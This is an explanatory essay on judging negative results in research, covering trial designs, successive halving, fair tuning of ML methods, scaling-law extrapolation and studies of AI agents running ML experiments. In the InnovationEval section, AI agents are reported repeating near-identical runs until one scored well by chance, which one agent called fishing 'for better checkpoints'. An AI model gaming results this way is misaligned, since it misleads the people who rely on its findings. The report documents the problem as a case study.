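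If the true response rate is 10%, the trial stops at the first stage 74% of the time and treats 15 patients on average. Stopping early spares patients an ineffective drug, and the full design still has 80% power. But a drug with a 30% response rate has a 15% chance of producing at most one response among the first ten patients, which would end the trial. Most of the design's false negatives therefore occur at the first stage.

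Kim and Schell (2019), in *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs*, found that all but two of 31 versions of Simon's "optimal" design with 80% power wrongly stopped more than 10% of good drugs at the first stage. They propose capping that loss at 10%, which can have only small drawbacks. In one case, the cap added one patient to the first stage and raised the average number of patients given an ineffective drug by fewer than two, while reducing the maximum size of the trial from 83 to 75.

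### Successive halving and Hyperband

Machine-learning researchers face a similar decision in hyperparameter tuning, the search for the settings, such as learning rate, under which a training method works best. Fully training a model with every setting would take too much computation. In successive halving, they train many models briefly, drop the worst performers and train the rest for longer. They repeat this until one model remains.

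*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example of successive halving that starts with 81 settings and keeps the best third, rather than half, after each round. All 81 get one unit of training, 27 get three units, nine get nine, three get 27, and the last gets 81. Each round uses at most 81 units, so the whole search uses at most 405, compared with the 6,561 needed to train every model fully.

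A model's error early in training may not predict its final error. Suppose that after *t* units of training, run A has an error of 20 + 30/*t* per cent and run B has 10 + 60/*t* per cent.

| Units of training | Error of run A | Error of run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 23% | 17% |
| 81 | 20% | 11% |

If the researcher drops the worse run after one unit, they will drop B, although it would have ended with about half of A's error. Repeating both runs would not change this decision, because B really is worse at that point. If the researcher waited until the fourth unit, they would keep B.

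Hyperband, the method introduced in *Hyperband* (2016), protects against this by running successive halving several times with different starting points. In the example with a maximum of 81 units, the most aggressive search starts by giving 81 settings one unit each. The most cautious trains only five settings, all to the end. Run B would be safe there only if it were one of the five. According to *DEHB* (2021), Hyperband is provably at most a constant factor slower than random search, which picks settings at random and trains each one fully.

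Learning curves cross in practice. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested successive halving on two sets of five learning methods, using the amount of training data as the budget. Successive halving almost always chose the best or second-best method in the set whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less reliably in the set whose curves crossed often. The methods were mostly traditional and the datasets modest, so curves may cross more or less often for large neural networks.

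One remedy is to predict where each learning curve will end and drop the candidates with the worst predicted results. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tried this with neural networks that predict clicks. It performed competitively, but the prediction method first needed complete curves to learn from, and the extra computing was better used on ordinary successive halving. Prediction may be worthwhile for a laboratory that already has complete curves from earlier work.

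### When early stopping is still right

Early stopping can be the better choice even when it discards some good settings. The 405 units above would cover only five full runs. If one setting in 20 is good, five settings chosen at random have a 23% chance of including a good one, while 81 have a 98% chance. Even if early stopping had a 50% chance of removing each good setting, the chance that at least one survived would be 87%.

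This reasoning fails if all the good settings start slowly, because the first cut may then remove them all. Early stopping therefore suits choosing among versions of one method, since their curves tend to have similar shapes and the runner-up may be nearly as good as the winner. It is much riskier for comparing a new research direction with a mature one. Their curves may have quite different shapes, over training time or as models grow, and the abandoned direction may have no good substitute.

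### How to recognise a filter that is too weak

If repeated pilots of the same idea lead to different decisions, each pilot is probably too weak a filter. Sim simulated 20 pilots of a treatment whose true effect was well above the smallest worthwhile effect. Under a strict confidence-interval rule, 11 supported running a main trial and nine did not. A real research team would have run only one of those pilots and treated its result as a finding about the treatment.

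Agreement between pilots is weak evidence that they screen ideas well, because pilots with very low power can agree simply by nearly always failing. With 50% power, two pilots of a good idea disagree half the time. With 15% power, they disagree only about a quarter of the time, because both fail in 72% of cases.

Effects that shrink sharply in the main study are another warning, since only exaggerated estimates pass a small pilot. The most direct check is to pick some rejected projects at random and give them the next, stronger test. This is expensive in medicine but often practical for training runs, where a researcher can let a few of the rejected runs finish. The number of runs matters, because by a rule of thumb that Leon and colleagues use for rare side effects, finding no winners among 30 rejected runs would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%.

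## Checking the implementation and the tuning before believing a failure

More subjects or runs cannot help if the experiment never tested the idea. In machine learning, this can happen because the code contains a mistake or because the researcher trains a new method with settings that suit the old one.

Poor hyperparameter tuning can lead researchers to abandon an approach that only needed better settings. A new method may seem not to work because it is under-tuned, while an under-tuned baseline makes the new method look good and the older approach look as if it has reached its limit. For example, if a new training method is really 1.1 times as fast as the old one and bad settings halve a method's speed, the new method appears 2.2 times as fast when only the baseline is badly tuned. When only the new method is badly tuned, it appears 0.55 times as fast, and the researcher drops it.

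### LSTMs that needed better settings

The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a 1997 design that processes text one word at a time. By 2017, published results suggested that newer designs had overtaken it. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested it against two of them, the Recurrent Highway Network and a design called NAS that was found by automated search. They used a program to tune all three, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The table gives the perplexity of models with 24 to 28 million parameters on two collections of text, Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better.

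| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier result | Penn Treebank, after tuning | Wikitext-2, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

With tuning, the LSTM went from last to first. It gained the most, probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned their own design heavily, which Melis and colleagues call "nearly unavoidable" during development. Copying settings from one dataset to another also hurt the LSTM. With the settings chosen for Penn Treebank, it scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, behind both rivals.

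Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, and on a third dataset the LSTM and the highway network practically tied. The LSTM's recovery was also short, because transformers appeared the same year and soon replaced it in most language work. Fair tuning had corrected the ranking of the designs in the comparison, but transformers, a better design, were not among them.

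### Transformer modifications in a shared codebase

After the transformer was published, researchers proposed many changes to it, but few came into wide use. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of these changes in one codebase and trained the resulting models with fixed settings. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

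Methods invented in the codebase succeeded, which raises the suspicion that other methods failed because the rebuilt versions lacked some detail. Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed it. They also tried to improve the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. Only two of the 25 other configurations they tried did better than 2.40, and the best reached 2.265.

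That is much better evidence than one failed run, though 25 configurations is a small search compared with the 1,500 trials for an LSTM. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful improvement should work without special tuning. This is a sensible rule for an engineer choosing an add-on, but a harsher test for a young research direction, because researchers have spent years fitting the standard settings to the standard method.

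Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated an earlier test of Transformer modifications with 19 newer ones in models of 1.2 billion parameters. Only two clearly beat the baseline after a correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. HyperConnections, which adds extra channels between layers, scored well below the baseline and also broke down at 3 billion parameters. But the shared code could not support one part of the method, and its inventors had reported success with the complete version in a far larger model. The experiment is therefore evidence against a partial version of HyperConnections in small models.

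### What fair tuning left of the faster optimizers

An optimizer is the algorithm that updates a network's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and papers commonly claim that a rival trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

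The researchers tuned every optimizer the same way. They changed one setting at a time, holding the rest at their best known values, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no single change helped. For larger models, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with model size, and for the largest, they predicted those values from the smaller models.

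To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss for each model size, with *D* as the amount of training data:

*L*(*D*) = *αD*⁻ᴮ + *β*

If a rival optimizer reaches loss *ℓ*, AdamW would need *D* = (*α*/(*ℓ* − *β*))^(1/*B*) data to match it. The speedup is *D* divided by the data the rival used. Because *B* is well below 1, small differences in loss become large differences in speed. If *B* were 0.3, cutting the part of the loss above *β* by 3% would give a 1.1-fold speedup, and cutting it by 19% would give a twofold one. A slightly under-tuned baseline can therefore produce a large apparent speedup.

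Tuning only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast in one widely copied recipe for a model of 100 million parameters. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best was about 1.1 times as fast and did not improve results on practical benchmarks.

Giving both optimizers identical settings would also have been unfair. The best weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Doubling the learning rate of another optimizer, Soap, from its best value eliminated its advantage over a weaker optimizer. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse during training, so comparing half-finished runs was unreliable.

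Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup, shows how a coding flaw can spoil a comparison that looks careful. Its inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

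A benchmark published at about the same time ranked the optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to that benchmark's smaller batches, which meant that its models processed less text before each update. Fair tuning therefore establishes a ranking only for the kind of training tested. The faster optimizers are still worth pursuing after the correction, because even a 1.1-times speedup can be valuable when a training run costs millions of dollars.

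### How 18 AI models handled failed experiments

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, describes 153 runs in which AI models did this kind of research alone. The company gave 18 models a public contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, which involves training a language model of 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Each agent had eight powerful GPUs, no internet access and, in the longest runs, more than a week. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. To register a record, an agent had to run its recipe with eight fixed seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices) and get an average loss below 3.27859, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

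Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 5 closed 54%, Kimi K3 52%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they treated bad results.

Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after testing one seed and treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. They also discarded gains too small to set a record alone. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalisation, which evens out the size of updates, because of a scaling error in its own code.

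Stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds, and used eight only when the expected gain justified the extra runs. They retested old failures when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retesting β₂, a setting that controls how long the size of past updates influences the optimizer. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of an earlier record recipe after a later change made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helpful together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

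The instructions deliberately omitted one useful fact, which the agents in 42 runs discovered for themselves. Repeating a recipe with the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable. This hardware noise was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so agents could compare two recipes more precisely by running both on the same seed. If *σₛ* is the standard deviation due to the seed and *σₕ* that due to the hardware, the difference between two runs has a variance of 2(*σₛ*² + *σₕ*²) on different seeds but only 2*σₕ*² on the same one, assuming that the seed affects both recipes equally. If *σₛ* is three times *σₕ*, one shared-seed comparison is as precise as ten ordinary ones. Sharing a seed does not always help this much. In the LSTM study, repeats with the same seed varied almost as much as repeats with different ones.

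Kimi K3 also showed how to debug a failure. Its version of Soap finished with a loss of 4.79, while the baseline reached about 3.31. The agent tested Soap on a tiny problem with a known answer, saw that its updates pointed almost at right angles to the useful direction, and found a fault in how the code carried old information forward. Fixing the fault cut the loss to 3.57. The agent then rejected Soap, which may still have been too early. In the optimizer comparison by Wen and colleagues, tuned Soap performed about as well as the method in this baseline, so the remaining gap of about 0.26 suggests bad settings or a second bug.

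These runs do not prove that careful handling of failures caused the better scores, since a more capable model may do everything better. Two runs of the same model typically finished 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs, so the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is weak evidence of a real difference. The contest also gives fast, clear feedback, which makes retesting much easier than in most research.

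### Abandoning a method that works

In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, an agent gave up on a method already known to work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way to improve an already trained model. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after allowing for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

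Both agents also produced false positives by repeating nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Extra runs help a researcher judge a method only if the researcher takes all of them into account.

The newer Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It began to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments. GPT-6 Astra built its entry on a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score of any agent. Owen and Bye conclude that these systems are still limited in carrying out ideas as well as in having them.

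Bayes' rule shows why Fable 5.1 should have suspected its own work first. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a method works, a working method passes each experiment half the time, and one that doesn't work passes 10% of the time. After three independent failures, the agent should still be 77% sure. If the same bug caused all three, they count as little more than one failure, and the agent should be about 91% sure.

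### A checklist for a negative result

A researcher can go through these steps before recording that a direction failed. The order matters because measuring the noise or tuning the settings wastes effort if the code is broken.

1. Reproduce a known result with the same code. Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on a different make of chip and got an average score of 0.4821, against 0.4820 before. The new method needs its own check, such as a small problem with a known answer or a review by its inventor.

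2. Measure run-to-run noise by training the baseline from several seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be half the measured one or six times as large. The power calculation used for pilot studies then gives the number of runs needed. Trying many ideas calls for a stricter threshold, because 19 useless changes tested at the 5% level have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success.

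3. Tune both sides equally. This means equal effort, with each method free to have its own best settings, and a comparison at the end of training. A new method with more settings may need more trials for an equally thorough search. The researcher should fix the number of trials in advance and rerun the winner on fresh seeds, or tuning becomes another way to fish for luck. If a thorough search still fails, as it did for the LSTM's rivals, blaming the settings is no longer a good reason to continue.

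4. State the scope of the negative. "HybridNorm failed to train at 3 billion parameters with these settings, from three seeds" is a finding, while "HybridNorm does not work" is a guess. The record should give the model size, the data, the settings tried, any missing parts and the smallest gain that the experiment could have detected. Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusions to their model sizes, benchmarks and shared recipe, and say that some of their failures might reverse at larger scale.

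5. Write a revival condition, a statement of what would have to change for someone to try the direction again. For HyperConnections it could be "retest when our code supports the missing part". For a setting like β₂ it could be any major change to the optimizer. "When computers are faster" is too vague, because it is always coming true. The condition should name an event that somebody will notice, a person who will watch for it and a budget for the retest. Until the event happens, the direction gets no more money, and a second failure under the new conditions is a much better reason to close it.

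## Testing whether an effect grows with scale

A new method can do worse than the baseline in a small experiment even when its code and settings have passed every check. The result may be accurate at that size but not for larger models, as would have been the case for AlexNet's predecessors in 1998. A researcher who suspects this has to find out whether the method's disadvantage shrinks as models grow, and does so fast enough to matter.

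### When two scaling laws cross

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its computing budget. For a computing budget *C*, the usual form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*E* is the irreducible error, which remains no matter how much computing is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible error, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it falls as computing increases. The reducible error plotted against computing on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −*α*.

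Suppose two methods have the same *E*, and the new one starts with 20% more reducible error but has an exponent larger by Δ. After the computing budget has grown *k* times, the ratio of the new method's reducible error to the old one's is 1.2 × *k*^(−Δ). The new method therefore has the lower error once *k* exceeds 1.2^(1/Δ), which is about 9,100 times the starting budget if Δ is 0.02 but only about 38 times if Δ is 0.05.

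| Computing, relative to the first test | New method if Δ = 0 | New method if Δ = 0.02 | New method if Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% worse | 20% worse | 20% worse |
| 10 | 20% worse | 15% worse | 7% worse |
| 100 | 20% worse | 9% worse | 5% better |
| 1,000 | 20% worse | 5% worse | 15% better |
| 10,000 | 20% worse | about equal | 24% better |

In the first row, the three methods look identical. By the third row, they are easy to tell apart, although one of the two improving methods is still behind. A researcher can therefore see that a method is catching up long before it pulls ahead.

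Predicting the budget at which it will win is much harder. If the first test cost $100, the crossing is at about $910,000 for a gap of 0.02 and about $3,800 for a gap of 0.05. Someone who knows only that the gap is between 0.015 and 0.025 can narrow the crossing only to between about 1,500 and 190,000 times the original budget.

### The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

Researchers often express such comparisons as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing the old method needs to match the new one. If the two methods have the same exponent and the same irreducible error, the gain is the same at every budget. If the new exponent is larger, the gain grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *α*ₒ/*α*ₙ), where *C* is the old method's budget and *α*ₒ and *α*ₙ are the old and new exponents.

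*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured how the gain from several well-known innovations changed with scale. Its transformers had a scaling exponent of 0.093 and its LSTMs 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. With these exponents, the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute budget grows tenfold. Extending the curves to 2017 budgets gives a gain of about 77-fold.

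Most of the other innovations gave small gains that did not depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimizer or the way it represents word order, and each change altered training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Reversing four of the improvements made since 2017 only moved the exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. The small gains also overlapped. If they had been independent, they and the switch from the LSTM would together have made training 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

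A second large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to use a growing compute budget. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into larger models. Two years later, the research behind a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and training data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gap between the two recipes narrows over the range Kaplan's team tested and widens beyond it. The small experiments therefore produced a false positive, because the 2020 recipe looked fine at every size tested. At 2023 budgets, the correction improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.7.

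Gundlach and colleagues warn that innovations whose benefits grow with scale may look modest at small scale, which makes them hard to identify before someone commits a lot of computing. They add that some methods might do worse in small models and better in large ones. Their data include no example of this. The transformer was ahead throughout the range they fitted, so a small test would have shown its advantage but badly underestimated its value. If the fitted curves were extended to smaller budgets, they would cross at around 10¹³ operations, about a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit.

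In Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments, the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. Extrapolating from these experiments to 2023, they estimate that all the innovations together made training 3,360 times as efficient. Changing the exponent gap by a quarter in either direction moves that estimate to 485 or 35,860, even with the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations.

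The exponent gap may also partly reflect tuning. At each size, Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, trying eight values, a far less thorough search than Melis and colleagues gave the LSTM. The transformer's exponent agrees with another group's measurements, but there was little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to check the LSTM's exponent against. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

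Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study it discusses understates the role of scale by counting mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. One study that Forethought cites estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and another estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. Both find that the gain grows with the computing budget, though they disagree about its size.

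### Small models need the most tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that such experiments mislead mainly because researchers do not tune them enough. They trained hundreds of models with randomly chosen settings at sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the best results, and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 settings per size, no scaling law was visible. The law was unreliable with 16 settings, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256.

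Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close in the smaller model and a 73% chance in the larger one. To have a 73% chance in the smaller model, the researcher would need to try 16 settings.

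Too little tuning can produce a false effect of scale. If a new method is more sensitive to its settings than the baseline, trying too few settings will make it look bad in small models and better in large ones, where tuning matters less. The researcher may then report that the new method overtakes the baseline as models grow, even though this crossover would disappear with proper tuning.

### Pre-norm and post-norm transformers

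Lourie and colleagues wanted to show that small experiments can settle a real question, so they returned to a dispute about normalization layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady size. The original 2017 transformer applied these layers after adding each block's output back to its input (post-norm). A 2018 design moved them to the start of the block (pre-norm), which made training more stable. An influential 2019 study still found post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. Most researchers accepted pre-norm only after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

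Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws on the two smaller model sizes and checked them on the largest. They state that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

| Parameters | Post-norm runs | Pre-norm runs | Cost, in billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 511 | 128 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 512 | 128 | 0.6 |
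| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 4 |

The whole study used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model. The 639 runs at the smallest size used almost none of it, so there was little reason to limit tuning at that size.

They then checked each assumption behind the comparison. Near the best settings, the results of a random search should follow a known statistical pattern, and both designs showed it, though post-norm did so only among its very best runs. Larger models should be easier to tune, which was clearly true of pre-norm but only slightly true of post-norm. Models with the same loss should do equally well on practical tasks regardless of design, and they did. Finally, the scaling laws should predict results at the held-out size, which pre-norm's law did very well and post-norm's did reasonably well.

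Pre-norm improved faster over the sizes tested, and it was forecast to stay ahead at larger sizes if both designs had the same irreducible error. If each had its own, post-norm appeared to overtake it eventually. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the data were most reliable.

The field had already reached that answer, so this was an easier test than judging a method whose future is unknown. As with the transformer modifications, preferring whatever is easier to tune puts young research directions at a disadvantage.

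Long extrapolation remained unreliable even with thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged farther out. At very large budgets the reducible error has almost vanished, so the forecast depends mainly on the irreducible loss, *E*, which small models hardly constrain. A small model's total loss of 4.0 could combine an *E* of 1.7 with a reducible error of 2.3, or an *E* of 1.9 with a reducible error of 2.1, and the difference matters only at larger scales. Their laws held over roughly a tenfold increase in size, and they advise against choosing whichever model has the lowest extrapolated loss.

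This weakens Gundlach and colleagues' forecast more than it weakens their measurements. The growth in the gain between reducible errors of 3.4 and 2.5 is close to data they collected. The 3,360-fold total for 2023 is extrapolated to a budget about a million times larger than the one at which they anchored the curve.

### How often a small ranking of training data holds

Most small experiments in industry rank several options at one model size, and developers then use the winner in a larger model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works for training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of collections, they then checked whether the one that did better in the small model also did better on ten sets of test questions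 at 1 billion parameters.

Ranking the collections with models of 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the computing needed for the full-sized models. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same computing. Extrapolating from several sizes can in principle predict that two collections will switch order at a larger scale, which ranking at one size cannot do, but here any benefit did not make up for the errors and extra computing.

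Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross but had difficulty separating real crossings from noise, since repeated billion-parameter runs could differ by two percentage points. The 80% figure also gives a mistake between two nearly equal collections the same weight as a mistake between two that differ widely. The study trained only one type of model on all the collections, so its result is weaker evidence about comparing a new research direction with a mature one.

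Some rankings reverse for a reason that researchers can identify in advance. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) compared strict and lenient filters for the image-and-text pairs used to train a vision model. At the smallest budget, keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. At 20 times the budget, the order reversed, because the longer run repeated the small, clean dataset so many times that further repetition added little. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found a reversal over a smaller range of scale. Repeating a set of Wikipedia-based text 36 times worked better than repeating it 24 times in a model with 35 million parameters, but clearly worse in one with 80 million.

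### Gains that shrink with scale

The strict data filter was a false positive in the small-scale test. New optimizers may be milder examples, since Wen and colleagues found that the optimizers' lead over AdamW shrank to about 1.1 times in the largest models they tested. Muon did best with ordinary amounts of data, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it when the models trained on at least eight times as much.

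In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that poor settings in the larger models caused much of the decline. A good learning rate for a narrow network can be wrong for a wide one, so they worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with size for each optimizer. Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but the advantage quickly disappeared without them.

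The two results are hard to compare directly because Wen and colleagues measured the 1.1 figure with eight times the usual amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues gave each model roughly the amount that makes best use of its computing budget. But the second study shows that a gain that shrinks as models grow can also be a false negative. Before concluding that a method does not scale, a researcher should check whether its settings were scaled properly.

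Researchers can also measure the wrong outcome at every size. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. They measured how well each model learned a particular task through further training, called fine-tuning, and how much it forgot. Muon always gave the lower loss before fine-tuning, but AdamW did better afterwards when the original training had used enough data. For one mathematics task, AdamW took the lead at 320 words or word-pieces of training text per parameter in a model of 30 million parameters, and at only 10 per parameter in one of 600 million. The usual recommendation is about 20. A scaling law for the loss before fine-tuning would have shown Muon ahead throughout.

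### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to be absent from small models and then appear in larger ones. Wei and colleagues popularized this idea in 2022. In their definition, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), a model performs at random until it reaches a certain scale, and well above random after that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation as examples. If many abilities behave this way, a small model's failure is poor evidence against a method meant to produce them.

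Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each symbol right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so a graph of that share shows almost no progress and then a jump.

This explains some of the reported cases but not all. Du and colleagues found that certain abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a tipping point. They write that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews later studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based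 Language Models* (2025) reports several such measures jumping together in a small model. A jump during one model's training differs from a jump between model sizes, but it shows that learning is not always smooth.

The practical advice for running a probe is to record a continuous score, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Magnusson and colleagues found this very useful for two programming tests. Small models almost never solved the problems, so their accuracy hardly helped rank the training data, but the probabilities predicted about 80% of the comparisons at a billion parameters. Using probabilities did not help on two mathematics tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

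If the continuous score is also flat, researchers can only guess that the ability will appear later. A more disciplined response would be to use the finding by Du and colleagues to set a revival condition, such as a training loss at which to test again.

### Designing the test

The sizes should be far apart. If a researcher measures two methods at two budgets that differ by a factor of *k*, and each measurement of reducible error has a random fractional error of *s*, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is 2*s*/ln *k*. When *s* is 1%, a tenfold difference in budget gives a standard error of 0.009, so an exponent gap of 0.02 would barely stand out. A thousandfold difference gives 0.003, which makes the same gap obvious. Lourie and colleagues covered about a thousandfold range of budgets between 4 million and 134 million parameters. A third size in the middle lets the researcher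 check whether the line is straight.

Both methods need tuning at every size, with most of the trials in the smallest models, where trials take the least compute and matter most. At larger sizes, the researcher can use scaling rules to choose the settings but should check that the best values are not at the edge of the search range. Qiu and colleagues point out that when loss scales with compute with an exponent of 0.05, even a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute.

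The main result should be the compute-equivalent gain at each size, measured against the method people would otherwise use today. An outdated baseline can show progress where there is none. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year simply because budgets grow, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays the same. A gain that rises across the tested sizes is a reason to continue even if it is still below 1. The researcher should compare the slopes within that range and treat any crossing point far beyond it as a rough guide.

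One larger run should then test the prediction. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that small models alone cannot establish that their results carry over to large ones. It also cites a case in which developers successfully predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The confirming run does not have to reach the crossing, which matters because many groups could not afford a run that large. In the example at the start, the new method would be 9% behind at 100 times the original budget if the gap is 0.02, and still 20% behind if there is no gap. The researcher should write down both predictions beforehand, along with how large a difference noise could produce.

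If the method's disadvantage has not shrunk by more than the noise, and the settings were scaled properly, the claim that the method needs only more scale has failed a fair test. If the disadvantage has shrunk but would disappear only at a scale far beyond any budget the funder expects to have, the direction may be good but wrong for that funder. It then makes sense to stop paying for larger runs and record the estimate of that scale, with its full range of uncertainty, as the condition for reviving the direction.

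## Searching when nothing pays until many steps are right

A larger experiment can save a method that improves with scale, but it does little for a research direction that produces nothing until a series of steps is right. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is useful for studying this difficulty because the designer of a test problem knows how many steps it requires and can count the attempts each search method takes.

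The learning program is called an agent. At any moment it is in some situation, called its state, and it chooses an action that leads to a new state. In a video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows and the action is a move of the joystick. A reward is a positive or negative number that the agent receives after an action. An episode is one complete attempt, such as one game.

### The Deep Sea problem

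*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem now known as Deep Sea. A diver starts in the top left corner of a grid with *N* rows and *N* columns. At every step the diver sinks one row and moves left or right, so an episode lasts *N* steps. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a penalty of 1. The diver can open it only by moving right at every step. Two buttons control the diver, and the one that moves right differs from square to square. Each correct move along the route carries a penalty of 0.01/*N*, while moving left carries none.

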